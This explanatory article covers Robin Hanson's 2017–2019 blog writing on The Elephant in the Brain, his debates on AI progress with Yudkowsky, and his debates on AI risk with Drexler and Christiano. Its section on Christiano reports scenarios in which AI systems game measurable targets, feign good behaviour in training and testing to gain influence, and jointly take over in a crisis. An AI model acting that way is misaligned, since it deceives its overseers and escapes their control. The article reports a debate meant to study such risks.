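# Overcoming Bias from 2017 to 2019: The Elephant in the Brain and Robin Hanson's skepticism about AI risk

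## The blog, its author and The Elephant in the Brain

Overcoming Bias is the blog of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. Between 2017 and 2019 he used it to write about *The Elephant in the Brain*, a book on hidden motives that he wrote with Kevin Simler, a software engineer and blogger. He also made a series of arguments there that most effort on the risks of advanced AI was premature.

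Hanson worked in AI research before turning to economics. George Mason University's staff biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, along with degrees in physics, philosophy and social science. The blog began in November 2006 as a group project on systematic mistakes in people's thinking. Early contributors included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky was a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. In 2009 he and other contributors moved to a new site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog.

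In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog about foom, a scenario in which one initially small AI system improves so fast that it soon outmatches the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious possibility because an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and a single project might pull ahead before anyone could copy or stop it. Hanson responded with the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases rather than from the inner workings of the case at hand. The closest cases he found were the arrivals of farming and industry. Each made the world economy grow many times faster, but the new methods spread among many competitors and no small group took over the world. Hanson expected another such jump, and thought the most likely cause was ems, which are software emulations of particular human brains. He described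 a society of ems in *The Age of Em* (2016).

### The argument of the book

Oxford University Press published *The Elephant in the Brain* in January 2018. The book is about hidden motives, which drive people's behaviour but which they do not admit, often even to themselves. Simler and Hanson call such a motive "an introspective taboo", by analogy with the elephant in the room that nobody will mention.

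The argument starts with competition for status and allies. Humans are social primates, and they compete because much of what they want (mates, friends, protection, a good position) depends on how others regard them. Open competition harms the group, so human groups developed norms against bragging, toadying and plain selfishness, and they punish people who break these norms or let others break them.

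Such a norm gives everyone a reason to evade it discreetly. Someone who seeks status while appearing to seek something nobler gets the status and avoids the punishment. A decent pretext is often enough to prevent an accusation.

Simler and Hanson explain self-deception with an idea from the biologist Robert Trivers, who held that people deceive themselves the better to deceive others. A liar has to keep two versions of events straight and worry about exposure, and other people are good at noticing the strain. Someone who believes the flattering version avoids both problems. The drawback is that a person who believes falsehoods will act on them. Simler and Hanson argue that the mind is divided, so the parts that evaluate actions can keep a fairly accurate picture while the conscious part, which manages social impressions, holds a more flattering one. They give the example of a religious believer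 who is certain of heaven but still afraid to die.

The second half of the book applies this to ten areas of life, from body language and laughter to religion and politics. In nearly every case, the authors state the official purpose of an activity, list behaviour it fails to explain, and look for another motive that explains the behaviour better. They often settle on signalling, which is behaviour that serves to show others a quality such as wealth, loyalty or intelligence. Hanson had been writing "X is not about Y" posts for years. He has also applied the pattern to academics and to people who warn about AI, though the book is not about AI.

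### Medicine

The official purpose of medicine is health. Simler and Hanson think it also serves to show concern, somewhat as a mother's kiss on a scraped knee does. Patients learn who will make an effort to help them, and the people who pay for or urge the treatment show their loyalty. This would explain why people paid for bloodletting and other useless or harmful treatments for centuries.

The book credits modern medicine with saving a great many lives through vaccines, emergency care and obstetrics, in passages that Hanson later quoted in self-defence in *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*. Its argument is about whether $7,000 of care a year leaves people in rich countries healthier than $5,000 would. Comparisons between regions suggest that it does not. Hanson's earlier Cato Unbound essay, *Cut Medicine in Half* (2007), cited one in which an extra $1,000 of spending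 in the last six months of life was associated with anything from five more days of life to twenty fewer. But regions differ in many ways besides their spending, so the book relies on a randomized trial.

That trial is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which the research institute RAND ran in the United States between 1971 and 1982. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) describes the design. RAND recruited 2,750 families at six sites, more than 7,700 people, none older than 61 at enrolment. It randomly assigned each family to one of five types of insurance for three to five years. One type made all care free. Three charged the family 25, 50 or 95 percent of each bill, up to a yearly ceiling of $1,000 or a set share of income, whichever was lower. The fifth provided free care through a cooperative with its own doctors.

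Families who paid 25 percent of their medical bills spent about 20 percent less than families with free care, and those who paid 95 percent spent about 30 percent less. In *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2012) reanalysed the data without the cooperative and estimated the second reduction at 39 percent. Most of the saving came from people who never went to the doctor, since treatment for those who did go cost nearly as much as anyone else's.

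Health changed much less. Brook, Ware, Rogers and their co-workers (1983) examined 3,958 participants aged 14 to 61 and found that free care slightly improved vision in people with poor eyesight and lowered diastolic blood pressure by 3 mm Hg in low-income participants with high blood pressure. Free care made no significant difference on eight other measures, and for the average participant the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a minimal effect. In a later summary, RAND reported that the poorest and sickest 6 percent did better with free care on 4 of 30 conditions, and projected about 10 percent lower mortality for those with high blood pressure.

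Hanson discounts both gains. In Overcoming Bias' *RAND Health Insurance Experiment*, he attributes the eyesight result to glasses, which he counts as physics, not medicine. The blood pressure result for the whole sample had a p-value of 0.03, meaning that luck alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. With thirty measures, we should expect about one such result by luck (30 × 0.03 = 0.9).

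Even if Hanson is right about this, the experiment measures what extra care does for health and has nothing to show about why people want it. People who use more of a thing when it is free may simply like bargains. For the motive the book relies on five predictions. If medicine is partly a display of concern, then people should:

- spend more when those around them spend more
- prefer treatments that take visible effort
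- judge doctors by public credentials more than by their results
- avoid questioning the quality of care
- rally to a dramatic illness while neglecting sleep, diet and exercise

Simler and Hanson find some support for each. For instance, only 8 percent of patients facing a dangerous operation would pay more than $50 to learn the patient death rates of the surgeons and hospitals they could choose from.

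### The dispute with Scott Alexander

In April 2024 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a prominent writer among rationalists (the community that grew up around LessWrong), attacked Hanson's view of medicine on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He understood Hanson to believe that medicine does not work at all. He replied that people who already have a disease now survive at higher rates, which better food or sanitation can hardly explain. For example, the share of heart attack patients who die within 30 days fell from 20 percent in 1995 to 12.4 percent in 2015.

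Hanson replied that he had never made such a broad claim. He said some treatments could be excellent even if the average extra dollar bought almost nothing. He conceded that some of his analogies might have misled people, including his comparison of medicine to casinos, where some visitors win but few can expect to.

Alexander was not satisfied, because someone who wants to halve medicine has to say which half, and Hanson had written that doctors see no difference between the care everyone gets and the care only some get. In Astral Codex Ten's *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, Alexander offered three positions to choose from. If nobody can tell good treatments from bad and the average treatment is worth having, there is no reason to cut. If nobody can tell and the average treatment is not worth its cost, antibiotics and cancer drugs are as suspect as anything else. If people can tell,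 Hanson roughly agrees with most doctors.

Hanson chose the last, but said that doctors identify far too little care as marginal. Overcoming Bias' *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine* gives patients five things to check to spot marginal care: the treatment's rating in the Cochrane reviews of medical evidence, whether low-spending regions use it, whether small hospitals use it, how strongly the doctor recommends it, and whether they themselves would pay for it without insurance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, Alexander apologized for doubting him and called Hanson's view "a pretty reasonable position", not far from his own.

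They went on disagreeing about the trials. By then there were four large ones to argue over.

| Trial | What differed between groups | Effect on care | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1971–1982 | Share of the bill that families paid | 20 to 30 percent less spending with cost sharing | Free care improved eyesight and blood pressure; little else changed |
| Oregon, from 2008 | A lottery for Medicaid, public insurance for poor people | More visits and more drugs | Better self-rated health and less depression; no clear change in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar |
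| Karnataka, India | Free or easier access to hospital insurance | More use of insurance, largely through spillovers between neighbours | 3 of some 650 estimates significant after correction |
| US taxpayers, 2017 | A letter urging uninsured people to buy cover | 1.3 percentage points more people insured | Deaths at ages 45 to 64 lower by 0.06 percentage points |

Alexander's main objection was that the first three trials were too weak to detect real benefits. Better insurance has to lead to more visits, the visits to diagnoses, the diagnoses to treatment, and the treatment to better health, and the measurable effect shrinks at each step. He used diabetes in the Oregon trial as an example. Insurance raised the share of people on diabetes drugs by about 5 percentage points, and the drugs lower HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, by about 1 point in those who take them. The expected change across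 the whole group is therefore 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 points, but the trial's margin of error ran from −0.1 to +0.1, so it could not have distinguished fully effective drugs from useless ones.

This is a good argument against reading Oregon as evidence that treatment fails. It is weaker for RAND, where the results for the average participant were fairly precise. There Alexander pointed instead to the pattern behind the blood pressure result. The effect was about three times as large in people with high blood pressure as in others, it was larger among the poor, and people with better insurance were 20 percentage points more likely to be on treatment. Chance would not be expected to make the effect larger in the people doctors treat. Cato Unbound's *Half Right* (2007), a reply to Hanson's essay, had already raised the harm to poor patients with high blood pressure while accepting the broader finding.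 The RAND trial also left out old people, who use a lot of medicine.

The taxpayer trial was big enough to measure an effect on deaths. Hanson objected that the result depended on the age range. The range the researchers chose gave a p-value of 0.01, while five alternatives gave values from 0.044 to 0.319. Jacob Goldin, one of the economists who ran the study, replied to both men that the team had picked the range to balance sample size against the rarity of death among the young. He added that there was no gap in deaths between the groups before the letters went out, and that one emerged and widened afterwards. Goldin regarded the trial as strong evidence that insurance lowers mortality but weak evidence of how much.

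One problem with Hanson's advice about paying out of pocket is that patients seem to be poor judges of which treatments they can do without. In the RAND trial, cost sharing reduced highly effective care and less effective care by roughly the same proportion. Goldin also pointed to a study of Americans aged 65 whose drug budgets varied with their month of birth. Those with smaller budgets bought fewer drugs and died more often, and the patients at highest risk of a heart attack cut back most on the drugs that would have helped them. Hanson could accept that patients judge poorly and still say, as he did in 2007, that cuts made so far have done little net harm, but it makes the half of medicine he considers useless much harder to identify.

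### Schooling and charity

In the chapter on schooling, Simler and Hanson ask why students act as if they wanted something other than learning. Anyone can sit in on lectures at Stanford without paying, but hardly anyone does. Pupils cheer when a teacher cancels a class. Employers pay much more for the last year of a degree than for earlier years, and graduates earn more even as waiters. Simler and Hanson conclude that a degree mainly certifies qualities the student already had, such as intelligence and a willingness to do dull work for years. That would also explain why an extra year of education raises a person's income more than it raises a country's. They add that states use schools to instil patriotism and to accustom children to routine and orders.

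The chapter on charity begins with the philosopher Peter Singer's thought experiment about a drowning child. Most people agree that they should wade into a pond to save a child even if it ruins their shoes, yet few give comparable sums to save children far away. Donors also say they care how well a charity performs, but few check. Simler and Hanson explain this pattern by what giving does for the giver. It feels good, and they trace that feeling to a wish for recognition, peer pressure and a preference for helping people nearby. They contrast this with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find where a donation does the most good, and present it as charity that really aims to help.

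Nintil's long critical review, *it is about signaling! :)*, argued that *The Elephant in the Brain* was too lenient towards effective altruists, who also belong to a club of clever and well-connected people that can advertise its members' talent. The reviewer counted this in the movement's favour because it directs vanity towards a good end. The review also denied that ordinary donors are hypocrites, since they say openly that they put family and community first, and few ever professed a duty to do the most good.

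### Reception and the problem of testing

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, had thought *The Age of Em* deeply mistaken. Writing for Econlib (2018), he called the new book "fundamentally right" but disagreed with its chapter on religion. Simler and Hanson treat belief largely as a by-product of the benefits of belonging to a group. Caplan replied that Luther and Calvin put doctrine first, and that this led to a century of conflict. The book explains dull sermons as a test of loyalty, but Caplan objected that lively mega-churches thrive. To its claim that fear of divine punishment keeps believers in line, he answered that strict Protestants behaved strictly even though they taught that conduct could not affect salvation. His general complaint was that Simler and Hanson seldom say when a practice was useful, or to whom. Quillette's *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018),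 another favourable review, focused on the consequences for public policy.

Caplan's complaint is related to a wider worry about explanations based on hidden motives. If people do not know their own motives, their denials are not evidence, and an ingenious writer can find a hidden payoff in almost any custom. The reviewer at Nintil made this objection most forcefully, accepting most of the book's facts about schools and hospitals but thinking that ignorance, bad incentives and inertia explained them more simply. Students say openly that they go to university to get a job. Someone who sat in on lectures for four years would have no way to prove it to an employer. Only 12 percent of the surgical patients had known that figures on death rates existed, and once told of them, 56 percent wanted to see them.

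Simler and Hanson answer partly by limiting their claim. They want to show that hidden motives are common and important, and they expect most readers to accept only "about 70 percent" of the book. The thesis could then survive any single failure, but this also makes it harder to refute. The five predictions about medicine are a better answer because they could have turned out false, but a rival account often predicts the same thing. For example, a patient who knows little and whose insurer pays will also pick the most expensive treatment, reasonably guessing that it is the best.

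Self-deception itself is easier to test experimentally, but Nintil's reviewer found only a handful of attempts. In the largest, which Trivers and two colleagues published in December 2017, 306 people watched videos of a man behaving well and badly and then wrote essays about him, with a bonus for the most persuasive. Among those who saw the good behaviour first, people asked to make him seem likeable privately rated him about 80 out of 100, while people asked to make him seem unlikeable rated him about 50. So participants came to believe what they could earn a bonus for arguing. But their guesses about how others would rate him were skewed in the same direction, and the experiment found no sign of the second, accurate picture that, according to Simler and Hanson, some part of the mind usually keeps.

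## Does AI progress come in a few large steps? The argument from 2017 to early 2019

Hanson's doubts about foom depend largely on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. A team that finds an improvement first is ahead by roughly the size of that improvement until its rivals copy it or find something as good. If improvements are small and frequent, the lead changes often and no team gets far ahead. If one improvement is worth more than all the others combined, the team that finds it could outmatch the rest of the world before anyone catches up.

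Hanson thought this affected what safety researchers should work on. He expected rapid change once AI could replace most workers, but he expected it all over the world at once. Designing one AI system so that its values never drift would protect people if that system dominated all others. If there were many systems of similar ability, someone would have to govern all of them, which Hanson thought would be difficult.

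### The AlphaGo Zero exchange

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had studied expert human games and used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It was better than any human after three days and became the strongest version yet.

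In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate. As he understood Hanson's view, AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge about each subject, with many specialised companies supplying the parts. AlphaGo Zero played better without the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries. Its design was simple, yet one laboratory was far ahead of everyone else. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than all of them, and no program had needed to improve its own design. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed game and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but he did not think progress should look like this if it had to be slow and specialised.

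Hanson replied on LessWrong that foom requires one system to outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Computer scientists already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero added one more, and he doubted it was close to the last one needed. To solve most real problems with software, people combine many such tools, and most of the difficulty is in managing the complexity. Hanson conceded that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

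Several readers thought Hanson was giving the evidence too little weight. One agreed that AlphaGo Zero settled nothing but said it was at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky, while Hanson seemed to treat it as none. Earlier game programs had relied on complicated knowledge of their game, and DeepMind had built a better player by removing it. Another commenter counted AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth case, because neural networks had already transformed image recognition and the playing of Atari video games. A reader who leaned towards Hanson suggested that it would count against him if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the right kind of evidence to look for.

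He later compared AlphaGo Zero to a big earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big ones happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. A possible second big advance came in December 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a day by the same method and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program. But a LessWrong reader estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, and that Stockfish might have gained about as much from the same hardware.

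The record of other technologies supports Hanson's view. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technological progress and measured each by how many years of earlier progress it was worth. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) reports that jumps worth more than about ten years seem to be rare, and that the group had verified around five. The group found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, but considered the question open.

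Yudkowsky's best example of an exception was human evolution. He thought humans had gained a great deal from having a better brain design than chimpanzees, while Hanson saw a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture. The blogger Peter McCluskey sided with Hanson in a comment, citing Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. On most parts of tests resembling IQ tests, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees, and they do better only at learning from others.

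### The citation test

In a podcast with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. In March 2018 Hanson answered with a test anyone could run on existing data. Researchers cite important papers more than minor ones, so in a field that advances by a few big steps, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of citations. If machine learning depends on big steps much more than other fields do, its citations should be more unequally distributed, but Hanson predicted that they would not be.

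The test uses a regularity that Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found in 14 disciplines. Radicchi and his co-authors divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. For papers from 1999, that average was 5.65 in aerospace engineering and 38.67 in developmental biology. An aerospace paper from that year with 20 citations scores 20 / 5.65 = 3.5, while a developmental biology paper with 100 citations scores only 100 / 38.67 = 2.6.

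After this division, the curves for all the disciplines nearly coincided. They were close to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score follows a bell curve. With the observed variance of about 1.3, the top 1 percent of papers in such a distribution receive about 12 percent of the citations, and the top fifth receive about 62 percent. The only computer science category in the study, cybernetics, also had a variance of 1.3.

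According to *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020), the curves coincide for citations in the early years after publication but not for later ones. Papers that three physics journals published in 1984 still had different curves 25 years later, even after the same kind of division.

Hanson soon added a caveat. Citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field rather than on the size of the advance it reports. If the best paper of the year always gets about the same share of its field's citations, a field with one giant breakthrough will have the same citation curve as a field with only modest improvements. He thought this unlikely, but the similarity of the curves across fields makes it more plausible. It would be odd if discoveries in mathematics, nuclear physics and tropical medicine all varied in size to the same degree. Researchers in all three may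 instead have similar habits, such as citing papers that others have already cited. Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

Citations also miss research that companies keep to themselves. Some of Hanson's readers pointed to fields such as algorithmic trading, where a firm loses money by publishing what it knows. He replied that people who called recent progress lumpy were pointing to published results, so it was fair to judge by those. That answers the claim about AlphaGo Zero, but it doesn't cover secret breakthroughs, which are the most likely to keep one company ahead.

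Nobody appears to have run the test as Hanson described it. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a study of 7.2 million computer science papers. It measures inequality in citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and 1 if a single paper gets them all. The coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The lognormal curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted has a Gini coefficient of about 0.58.

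The two figures are not strictly comparable, so this is weaker evidence against Hanson's prediction than it looks. Lu and her co-workers tracked the citations made in each calendar year, while the older study followed papers published in the same year. Lu and her co-workers also compared different years of computer science rather than different fields. They attribute their result to crowding, since more than half of all researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI, but researchers can crowd around a fashion as well as a big advance. The study's measure of topic concentration can also fail to reflect a big step. It stayed flat through the deep learning boom that the image recognition program AlexNet started in 2012, and rose only from 2017.

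*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that, in every field examined, citations are more unequal among papers that apply AI to other sciences than among other papers, with the top fifth of the AI papers receiving about 80 percent of their citations. But this finding is about how scientists use AI and has little bearing on how AI itself improves.

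Even a perfect measure of the size of ideas could miss a sudden jump in results. One of Hanson's readers gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. The wiki entry *Lumpiness* makes the general point that ideas can accumulate smoothly while ability jumps, if a system works well only once the last missing part is in place. Hanson had already named nuclear weapons as an exception to the usual pattern, so the disagreement is about whether AI is also an exception.

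### Many services or one system?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, published in January 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a different argument against a single dominant AI. Drexler (2019) expected AI to surpass human ability as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but do nothing except translate text.

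Some services would build new services, so the collection could eventually do any task. The services would also speed up AI research, perhaps enormously. But the improvements would come through many separate tools, and no system would need to rewrite itself or have goals of its own.

Hanson discussed the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (February 2019) and distinguished its argument from his. He had been writing about whether innovation comes in large or small pieces, while Drexler was writing about whether one system does many jobs or only a few. Either kind of lumpiness could exist without the other. For instance, a single system might be able to do every job while a dozen companies compete to improve similar systems in small steps.

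Drexler's critics doubted that narrow services could keep up with a single agent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, pointed to the success of end-to-end training, in which one network learns to go from raw input to final output without people dividing the work into stages. Such training had beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. Shah expected services to come first, because structured methods need less computing power, but thought that a single agent would do better at most tasks once someone could build one. Drexler, who had heard this objection while drafting the report, answered that end-to-end training is powerful within a limited task, but that broad ability comes best from combining focused skills.

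McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, was partly persuaded. Software is usually easier to develop when it is built from separate modules, but McCluskey thought this advantage mattered less in machine learning. McCluskey also worried that human checks would slow the work. If people asked for a cure for cancer, they would have to divide the job into smaller goals and approve each one, which might take hours or months longer than leaving the job to an agent. McCluskey could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong reason to prefer the agent, but found this one close enough to be unsettling.

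McCluskey also proposed a test of Drexler's view on modularity. A self-driving car should contain more than ten separately trained machine learning modules if Drexler was right, and fewer if he was wrong. A quick search did not settle the question.

Richard Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo added that people use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many AI services also needed the same abilities, building one system that had them all would take fewer resources.

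Hanson thought these critics were repeating an old mistake about firms. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to end with a few giant companies, and many people still find that plausible. Economists have since found that firms do better to make something themselves, rather than buy it, when it needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson expected AI services to follow the same pattern. He noted that even the best machine learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and thought that systems with a much wider scope would need more.

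But the same economics predicts large firms where work is hard to divide or where one big investment can serve many products. Hanson's comparison shows that large size needs a reason, and Ngo had offered one by arguing that shared abilities make AI one of these cases.

### How the number of steps affects a surprise

Lumpiness also affects the chance that human-level AI arrives with little warning. Hanson explained this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), using an average wait of two centuries as his example. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast.

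Suppose that human-level AI needs one discovery, which could come at any time, and that the average wait is 200 years. The chance that it comes within ten years is 1 − e^(−10/200), or about 5 percent. Suppose instead that it needs four discoveries in sequence, with an average wait of 50 years for each. The average total is still 200 years, but all four would have to come within ten years. We should expect 10/50 = 0.2 discoveries in that time, and the Poisson distribution then gives a chance of about 0.006 percent for four or more.

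That tiny figure assumes that nobody has made any of the four discoveries yet. The chance rises quickly as fewer remain:

| Discoveries still needed | Chance of finishing within ten years |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.006% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 18% |

Someone who had no idea which row applied and weighted them all equally would again get about 5 percent. Small steps therefore make a surprise unlikely only for people who can tell roughly how far away the goal is. Hanson accepted this condition and thought researchers with long and broad experience of AI could tell that the goal was not close.

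### Developments since 2019

Hanson's critics have turned out to be more nearly right about the range of tasks that one system can do. Developers now train one large model on a very broad collection of material and then adapt it to many uses. People use Claude, GPT or Gemini for translation, programming and mathematics, which once needed separate systems. Training such a model is expensive but adapting it is comparatively cheap, and these economies of scale favour a few large developers.

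These models also count against Hanson's reply about AlphaGo Zero, in which he expected broad ability to require complicated combinations of many tools. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post in 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 used a simple, standard design. It improved substantially on GPT-2 just by being bigger, and could attempt many tasks without special training for each. Hanson had agreed that more capability without more complexity would be relevant evidence, and GPT-3 comes close to that. In Hanson's favor, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has attributed GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 to many small improvements.

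The gap between developers is better evidence for Hanson. Kokotajlo estimated in 2021 that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everything else, but rivals closed that lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell general-purpose models of broadly similar ability, and none of them has come close to outgrowing the rest of the world.

Comparing the models on sale would not reveal a lead that a company kept secret. A short lead also matters more when progress is faster. If AI systems came to do most of the work of improving AI, a three-month lead could matter as much as a lead of several years does now. Some of Hanson's readers argued similarly in 2018 that steady progress so far shows only that AI has not yet reached the threshold at which self-improvement takes off. Hanson answered that anyone who cites AlphaGo Zero as a sign of new lumpiness is already claiming that AI has crossed some relevant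 threshold. Years of close competition before self-improvement must count as evidence against foom if a large jump in that period counts as evidence for it.

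## Would smarter AI agents serve people worse? The exchange with Paul Christiano in 2019

Even if many AI systems improve side by side, as Hanson expected, people could still lose out if those systems served them badly. By 2019 Hanson had heard many people say that they worried less about foom but had new, equally serious fears. He replied at length to one account of such fears, by Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI.

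### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways people could lose control of the future without one system suddenly overpowering everyone. Both assume that AI first spreads widely through the economy. In *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020), Ben Pace of LessWrong roughly defined this gradual pace as the world economy doubling over four years before it ever doubles in one.

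The first scenario starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would make a good leader is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Machine learning is very good at the first kind of task because it can search a huge number of strategies for ones that raise a score.

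Christiano expected this to widen a gap that already exists. Police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safe, at first by preventing crime but eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures, but in time fixing the measures would become too complicated for them, and they would hand that job to systems trained in the same way. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

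Tobias Baumann, a researcher who commented on the post, asked why AI should make this worse, given that people in organisations already chase whatever they can measure. Christiano answered that current machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that advanced AI need not have this bias.

In the second scenario, AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system with some unrelated long-term goal could reason that it will gain influence only if its developers deploy it, which they will do only if it scores well. It would then do well in training only as a way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour might not help, because such a system would also try to pass the test.

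Christiano was reassured somewhat that training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough for this kind of deception. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. These systems would do useful work for years, with occasional failures such as an automated company taking its investors' money. Then, in a war or a serious cyberattack, many might fail together, and the influence-seeking ones would no longer have a reason to cooperate with human institutions.

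Richard Ngo doubted this last step. The systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. World leaders could do enormous damage if they all launched coups at once, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai, another regular contributor to LessWrong, pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo thought a joint takeover would be difficult for systems as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

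Christiano was describing what failure would look like if it happened. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Hanson's case from economics

Hanson answered Christiano in April with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), arguing that these scenarios did not fit what economists know about agents. He had earlier made a similar objection to Yudkowsky, that foom did not fit what economists know about growth.

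In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent is the person or system that carries it out. The principal has to cover the cost of the agent's work. The agent may earn more than this cost because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Economists call the extra an agency rent. The principal can also get less than they wanted without the agent gaining anything, which Hanson called agency failure.

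Hanson thought both kinds of loss should grow roughly in proportion to how much people delegate. If they delegate twice as much and get twice as much value from it, they should expect to lose about twice as much to rents and failures. As he read Christiano, the losses would have to grow so much faster than the benefits that better AI would leave people catastrophically worse off. He knew of no research on agency that supported this.

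He also denied that intelligence is what makes agents hard to manage. Economists have found many things that do, such as:

- information and actions that the principal and rival agents cannot see
- results that depend heavily on luck
- impatience and fear of risk
- agents with no close substitutes
- agents who can easily coordinate with one another

Most models already assume that agents reason perfectly, which makes them as smart as any agent could be. The rents in those models are usually modest.

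Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage a kingdom but knows far less than any competent minister. He did not think it obvious that the child would do worse on average by choosing a more capable minister, or that the most capable ministers would produce the worst outcome, and he suspected the opposite.

He concluded that the burden of argument lies with anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different from the agents economists have studied. (Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent".) He added that even unusually severe agency problems would not justify trying to solve them so far in advance.

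The claim about intelligence holds only if everything else stays the same, and AI could change several other items on Hanson's list. Companies can copy an AI system cheaply, so a principal would have many close substitutes to choose from. But copies of one system might coordinate easily, and people may be unable to follow how a system reached its decisions. AI could make agency problems better or worse even if intelligence alone does no harm.

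### A worked example

A simple example shows where rents come from and why Hanson expected them to grow in proportion. Suppose a project pays the principal 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The probability of success is 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 otherwise, and effort costs the agent 10. The principal can see whether the project succeeded but not whether the agent made an effort, and cannot fine the agent for failure.

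The principal therefore offers a bonus, *b*, for success. An agent that works expects 0.8*b* − 10, and one that does not expects 0.4*b*. Working is at least as good if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*, which means *b* ≥ 25.

With a bonus of 25, expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20. The work costs the agent 10, so the agent's rent is 10. The principal keeps 80 − 20 = 60 on average, more than the 40 they would get by paying nothing and accepting no effort. If the principal could see the effort, they could pay 10 and keep 70.

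The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Smallest bonus that works | Expected pay | Agency rent | Left for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 25 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Payoff and cost of effort both double | 50 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| More capable agent: effort raises the chance to 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 72 |
| Success says less about effort: the chance without effort is 0.5 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 53.3 |

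Doubling both the payoff and the cost doubles the rent and leaves each share the same, as Hanson supposed. A more capable agent even earns a smaller rent, because its success is better evidence of effort. The rent rises when success is a less reliable sign of effort.

The rent also depends on the rule against fines. If the principal could pay 15 for success and charge 10 for failure, the agent would do no worse by working than by not working, and its expected pay would be 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10, which leaves no rent. This helps explain why competing agents would not bid their rents down to nothing, a puzzle Wei Dai raised in a later discussion. Here, an agent that offered to work for a bonus below 25 would have no reason to work once hired. Competition could remove the rent only if agents could pay for the job in advance or accept a penalty for failure.

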